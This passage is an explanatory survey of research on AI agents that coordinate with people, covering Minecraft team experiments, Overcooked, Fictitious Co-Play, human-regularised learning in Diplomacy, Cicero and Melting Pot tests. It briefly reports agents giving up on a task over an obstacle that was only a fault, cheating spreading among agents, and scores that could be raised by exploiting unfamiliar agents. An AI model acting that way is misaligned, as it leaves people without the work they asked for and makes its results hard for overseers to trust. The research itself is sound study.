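*A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) gave four agents the goal of defeating the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent. They succeeded after 27 hours and 605 deaths, or about 5.6 deaths per agent per hour, compared with 0.2 in Civ50. One explanation is that agents can tell whether a dragon is dead, so they can see that dying along the way doesn't matter. "Thriving" gives them no such test, so avoiding death may have seemed the safest interpretation. But the two experiments also used different models, team sizes and time limits, so the goal may not be the main cause.

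Y Combinator and Olam Labs also had teams of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 play against each other. In one game, a fault stopped the agents from breaking blocks. The GPT agents found a way round it and told their teammates, while some of the Claude agents decided that blocks couldn't be broken and gave up, 快科技 reports. In another game, with 50 agents on each side, GPT won six of seven matches. Sharing what works is useful in a team, but it is also how cheating spread in Vaid's networks. A designer who rewards agents for sharing discoveries therefore needs a way to check those discoveries.

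Civ50 had no human players, so nobody living in it could tell the agents whether it was thriving.

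## Whether agents trained without people can work with people

Leaving people out of a world, as Civ50 did, saves them a great deal of time. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained each of their agents for a billion steps of a cooking game. People play that game at five steps a second, so training one agent with a human partner would have taken more than six years of continuous play. Training agents with each other and introducing them to people only at the end works very well for chess and Go, but often fails in games where the players have to cooperate.

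### Private conventions

Suppose two players each choose left or right without talking. Both get 1 if they match and 0 if they don't:

| | Partner goes left | Partner goes right |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent goes left** | 1 | 0 |
| **Agent goes right** | 0 | 1 |

An agent in self-play starts by choosing at random. If it happens to choose left slightly more often, left earns slightly more, so training makes it choose left more often still. Soon the agent and its copy always go left and earn 1 every time. Another training run could just as easily produce an agent that always goes right. That agent also earns 1 every time with its own copy, but the two agents earn nothing when paired with each other.

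When the agent plays with people, its reward depends on their habits. If nine people in ten go left, an agent that settled on left earns 0.9 on average and one that settled on right earns 0.1. More self-play can't fix this, because both agents already get the highest possible reward in training. If the game is repeated, an agent could watch its partner and switch sides, but an agent trained only with copies of itself has never needed to do this.

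*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) cites a much stranger private convention among agents that learned Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. The agents hinted "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, which a human partner would not immediately understand.

Competing with people is easier for these agents than cooperating with them, because an opponent's mistake usually helps the agent. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, an agent plans for the opponent's best move and expects a reward of 3, but the person makes a mistake and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative version, the agent expects 8, but the person's mistake leaves both with 1. The capture-the-flag agents played well with human teammates, but Carroll and colleagues suspect that this came more from individual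 skill than from coordination.

### Overcooked

To test this, Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a small kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and serve it, and both get a reward of 20. In some of the five kitchens the cooks easily bump into each other, and in others they have to divide up the work.

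The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen and used half of the recordings to train a network to imitate a human player. They then compared agents trained by self-play, in a small population, or with the imitation as their partner. The first two kinds did extremely well with their usual partners but much worse with a second imitation, trained on the other half of the recordings.

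Sixty people then played in all five kitchens, each person paired with one kind of agent. The agents trained with the imitation earned more than the others in three kitchens and about the same as the best of them in the other two. The self-play agents did not adapt to their human partners. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only the top one and waited beside it while their partner filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they acted as if everyone would walk in one direction and kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

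The difference was smaller with real people than with the imitation, perhaps because people worked out the agents' habits and adapted to them. Carroll and colleagues also excluded 41 games, many because the person was just getting in the agent's way to see what would happen. With those games included, the advantage over self-play narrowly missed statistical significance. The excluded games are relevant to open-ended worlds, where many people will also obstruct agents to see how they react.

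### A varied set of partners

Strouse and colleagues asked whether enough variety among artificial partners could replace the human recordings. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has three steps:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, so that they settle on different conventions.
2. Keep three versions of each: one from before training, one that earns about half the final reward, and the finished agent.
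3. Train a new agent with these 96 partners, which no longer learn. Since they can't adapt to the new agent, it has to adapt to them.

They tested the new agent with 114 people, who each played 20 one-minute games and earned ten cents for every dish. Teams with the new agent served significantly more soup than teams with agents trained through self-play, together in a population, or with an imitation of people. People also preferred the new agent to all three, though the preference over agents trained with an imitation was only just statistically significant.

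The weaker partners turned out to matter most. These are the average numbers of dishes served when the partner was an imitation of a human player:

| Training partners | Dishes served |
|---|---|
| 32 agents, finished versions only | 4.7 |
| 4 agents, all three versions | 8.4 |
| 32 agents, all three versions | 10.6 |
| 128 agents, all three versions | 10.8 |

An agent trained only with experts apparently struggles to work with beginners, and most people in a new game are beginners.

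The study is good evidence that variety can beat a small amount of human data, in this case five recorded games per kitchen, half of which went into the training partner. The researchers also used a model that imitated people to choose the number of partners, so human data affected the design, although none of it went into the training.

A more serious limitation is that all the partners had the same reward, so they differed in skill and habits but not in goals. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, a 2023 paper on human preferences in Overcooked, gives an example from a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes. A person wanted to make only tomato soup, but an agent trained by Fictitious Co-Play added onions, which made the soup worthless.

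Researchers can also deliberately look for partners with varied conventions and train agents with them. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) did this and tested the agents with 25 people. In the ring-shaped kitchen, its agent was the only one to score higher with people than an expert human partner did.

### Staying close to human play

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. They write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. Winning is very hard without support from other players, so a player has to know what potential allies expect, which an agent doesn't learn from self-play alone.

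One solution is human-regularised learning, which rewards an agent for doing well but penalises it for departing from human habits. The agent chooses its policy π to maximise

E[reward] − λ D(π ‖ τ)

where τ is a model of human play, trained on records of people's games, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's policy and that model. If λ is 0, the penalty disappears and the agent simply maximises reward, as in ordinary self-play. If λ is extremely large, the agent copies the human model, including its mistakes. In between, the agent departs from human habits only when it gains enough by doing so.

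For a single choice, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to

τ(a) × e^(Q(a)/λ)

where Q(a) is the expected reward for action a. In the matching game, suppose that people go left 90% of the time but the agent's partner has settled on always going right:

| λ | Chance that the agent goes right |
|---|---|
| Extremely large | 10% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 0.1 | Over 99.9% |
| 0 | 100% |

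With λ at 1, two agents that had both settled on going right would gradually switch. Each would go right 23% of the time, then 6%, and they would end up going left about 96% of the time, as people do. With λ at 0.1, they would keep going right, although agents that started from human habits would still settle on going left.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used this method to train Diplodocus for a version of the game without conversation. Diplodocus uses a range of values of λ to predict the other players, but a very low one to choose most of its own moves. It therefore expects others to play roughly as people do, but has more freedom to find better moves itself.

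The researchers ran a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Each game had six people and one agent. The people knew an agent was playing but not which player it was. Seven equally good players would each average about 14%.

| Agent | Training | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a penalty for departing from human play | 27% |
| Diplodocus-Low | The same, with a wider range of λ | 26% |
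| BRBot | Play against an imitation of people | 23% |
| DORA | Self-play without human data | 13% |

Each agent played only 50 games, so the differences between the top three could easily be luck. DORA's result is harder to attribute to luck. The same self-play method had reached superhuman level in a two-player version of Diplomacy, where there is nobody to cooperate with, but it did slightly worse than average among people.

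Cicero also negotiates in English. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) describe how it predicts what the other players will do, chooses a plan, and has a language model write messages that fit the plan. The training data came from 125,261 online games. About a third of them included conversation, with 12.9 million messages in total. In 40 games against 82 people, Cicero's average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game.

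These results show that an agent can learn to cooperate with people without practising with them, if it has enough records of people playing with each other. Those people played the games for their own enjoyment, so producing the records took them no extra time, but a new open-ended world has no such records.

Cicero's games were also anonymous. The website had told players that the site took part in AI research, but nobody told them that a particular opponent was an agent, so we don't know whether they would have trusted Cicero as much if they had known. Cicero planned its messages around the current turn and did not account for how they might affect a relationship over time, which matters more in a world where people meet the same agent repeatedly.

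### Tests with unfamiliar agents

Researchers who can't test with people often use unfamiliar agents instead. Melting Pot is designed for such tests. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded it to over 50 game worlds and more than 250 test situations. Designers can train their agents in a world for as long as they like. The test then puts those agents in the same world with others they have never met.

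The tested agents are sometimes the majority, who have to cope with a few newcomers, and sometimes visitors, who have to fit in. In one test, four visitors who prefer red berries join twelve agents who plant green ones. A visitor gets a reward of 2 for eating a red berry and 1 for a green one, but berries of either colour ripen faster when more of the plants are that colour. The visitors are too few to change what everyone plants, so they do better by accepting green.

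The score starts from R, the average return of the tested agents, leaving out everyone else. Melting Pot rescales it as

score = (R − R_worst) / (R_best − R_worst)

The worst result usually comes from an agent that acts at random, and the best from an agent trained on the test itself. If these two agents earn 2 and 8 and the tested agents average 5, the score is 0.5.

This can be misleading when the random agent does unusually badly. If it earns −40 and the best agent earns 10, an agent that earns nothing scores 0.8. Something like this happened in a game called Coins, where trained agents got high scores although none had learned to cooperate. In one cooking test, however, the random agent beat all the trained ones because it stayed out of its competent partners' way.

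The score also ignores what happens to the unfamiliar agents, so the tested agents could raise it by exploiting them. Agapiou and colleagues suggest measuring the unfamiliar agents' returns separately, to indicate how the tested agents might affect people.

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), which introduced the tests, found that training agents on the group's total reward often made them less robust with new partners than training them on their own reward. In the later version of the tests, agents rewarded for the group's average also did worse overall. But they did much better in Clean Up, where somebody has to do unrewarded cleaning that benefits everyone. No other kind of agent clearly beat random play in that game.

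*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports on a 2023 competition with four of these worlds and 51 hidden test situations. Eight of the 23 teams in the final beat the best earlier result, some with hand-written rules. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) estimated the entries' social abilities from the situations where they did well. The top entries tended to do best where no cooperation was necessary, and some lower-scoring entries seemed better at cooperating. The winner used a policy written for those particular worlds. A high score was therefore poor evidence of the ability the contest was designed to measure.

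A 2024 contest tested language-model agents in Concordia, software that simulates social situations in text. According to *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025), some did moderately well at negotiation, but they struggled when they had to persuade others or enforce norms.

### Many worlds instead of many partners

Carroll and colleagues had trained a separate agent for each kitchen. They guessed that an agent trained on many kitchens might have to learn more general ways of coordinating, which could make self-play work after all. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) later found that self-play across many environments produces agents that can work with new partners, including people, in environments they haven't seen.

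A likely reason is that a convention such as "always use the top pot" doesn't work in a kitchen with no top pot. An agent that is repeatedly placed in new environments has to pay attention to what its partner is doing. But conventions that work everywhere, such as always passing on the right, could survive this kind of training.

In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang and Liang (2026) varied both partners and environments, and got the best results of the methods they compared. Part of their agent predicts what will happen next, and that part's internal representation also indicates how skilled the partner is.

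People remain harder for agents to work with than artificial partners. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) trained agents with a variety of imperfect partners and tested them with 40 people in Overcooked. The agents coordinated well and had fewer collisions, but they generally scored lower with people than with other agents, partly because some people had more experience of the game than others. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) notes that researchers rarely check whether the agents that do best with artificial partners also do best with people, and describes a planned test of this with 100 participants.

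### Language models and recordings of people

Agents built on language models have already learned English and many customs from human text, so they don't have to invent conventions from scratch. In *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (2026), a language model chose the strategy in a team combat game and policies trained by reinforcement learning carried it out. These agents won 23 of 90 games against teams of people. Agents with hand-written rules won 12, and agents trained only by reinforcement learning won one. Nine of the 15 participants found the language-model agents the most human-like, although the agents' average rating for human-likeness was no better than neutral. The people were opponents, so we can learn little from this result about how good these agents would be as partners.

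A final score is not enough to judge an agent as a partner. In Strouse and colleagues' study, people served about as much soup with agents trained in a population as with agents trained on an imitation of people, but clearly preferred the latter. *CollabBench* (2026) criticises score-only tests for a similar reason, and uses language models to simulate players with different personalities. *Evaluating Generative Models as Interactive Emergent Representations of Human-Like Collaborative Behavior* (2026) pairs language-model agents with real people in a two-dimensional world and asks the people how satisfied they were.

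Shared worlds could also use the kind of records that made Cicero possible. *PLAICraft* (He, Weilbach and colleagues, 2025) records people playing Minecraft together through a web browser, where they can talk to whoever is nearby in the game. Each player's data includes synchronised recordings of their screen, the sounds they hear, their speech, and their mouse and keyboard actions. A model trained on this could learn, for example, that people usually stop what they are doing when somebody shouts for help.

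Such a model could replace τ in human-regularised learning. But the recordings show people interacting with other people, and people may treat an agent quite differently. The recordings also show what people did, which isn't always what they would have wanted an agent to do.

### Which tasks still need people

Training with varied artificial partners can probably replace training with people for short tasks with a shared goal, such as carrying a log with a stranger. Partners in these tasks differ in walking speed, skill and which way they turn, and a designer can generate these differences without knowing much about people.

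This gets harder as the number of conventions grows. Five either-or conventions have 32 possible combinations, and 20 have more than a million. An agent may learn each convention separately, but Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that complex games could require an unrealistically large population. The approach won't work for language, because no practical number of randomly trained partners will happen to speak English. Agents need human data to learn a language, although results from Cicero suggest that recordings can be enough.

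Training with varied artificial partners is least useful when people want different things. A designer can give the partners different aims, but first has to know which aims people are likely to have. In the Playhouse, agents trained on a few scripted tasks couldn't handle the range of people's requests. An agent could learn to carry logs with anyone and still build the bridge where nobody wants it. For tasks like this, people need to supply some of the goals or judgements during training.

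All these agents still need testing with people, but that takes much less time than training. The 114 participants in Strouse and colleagues' study played for a total of 38 hours.
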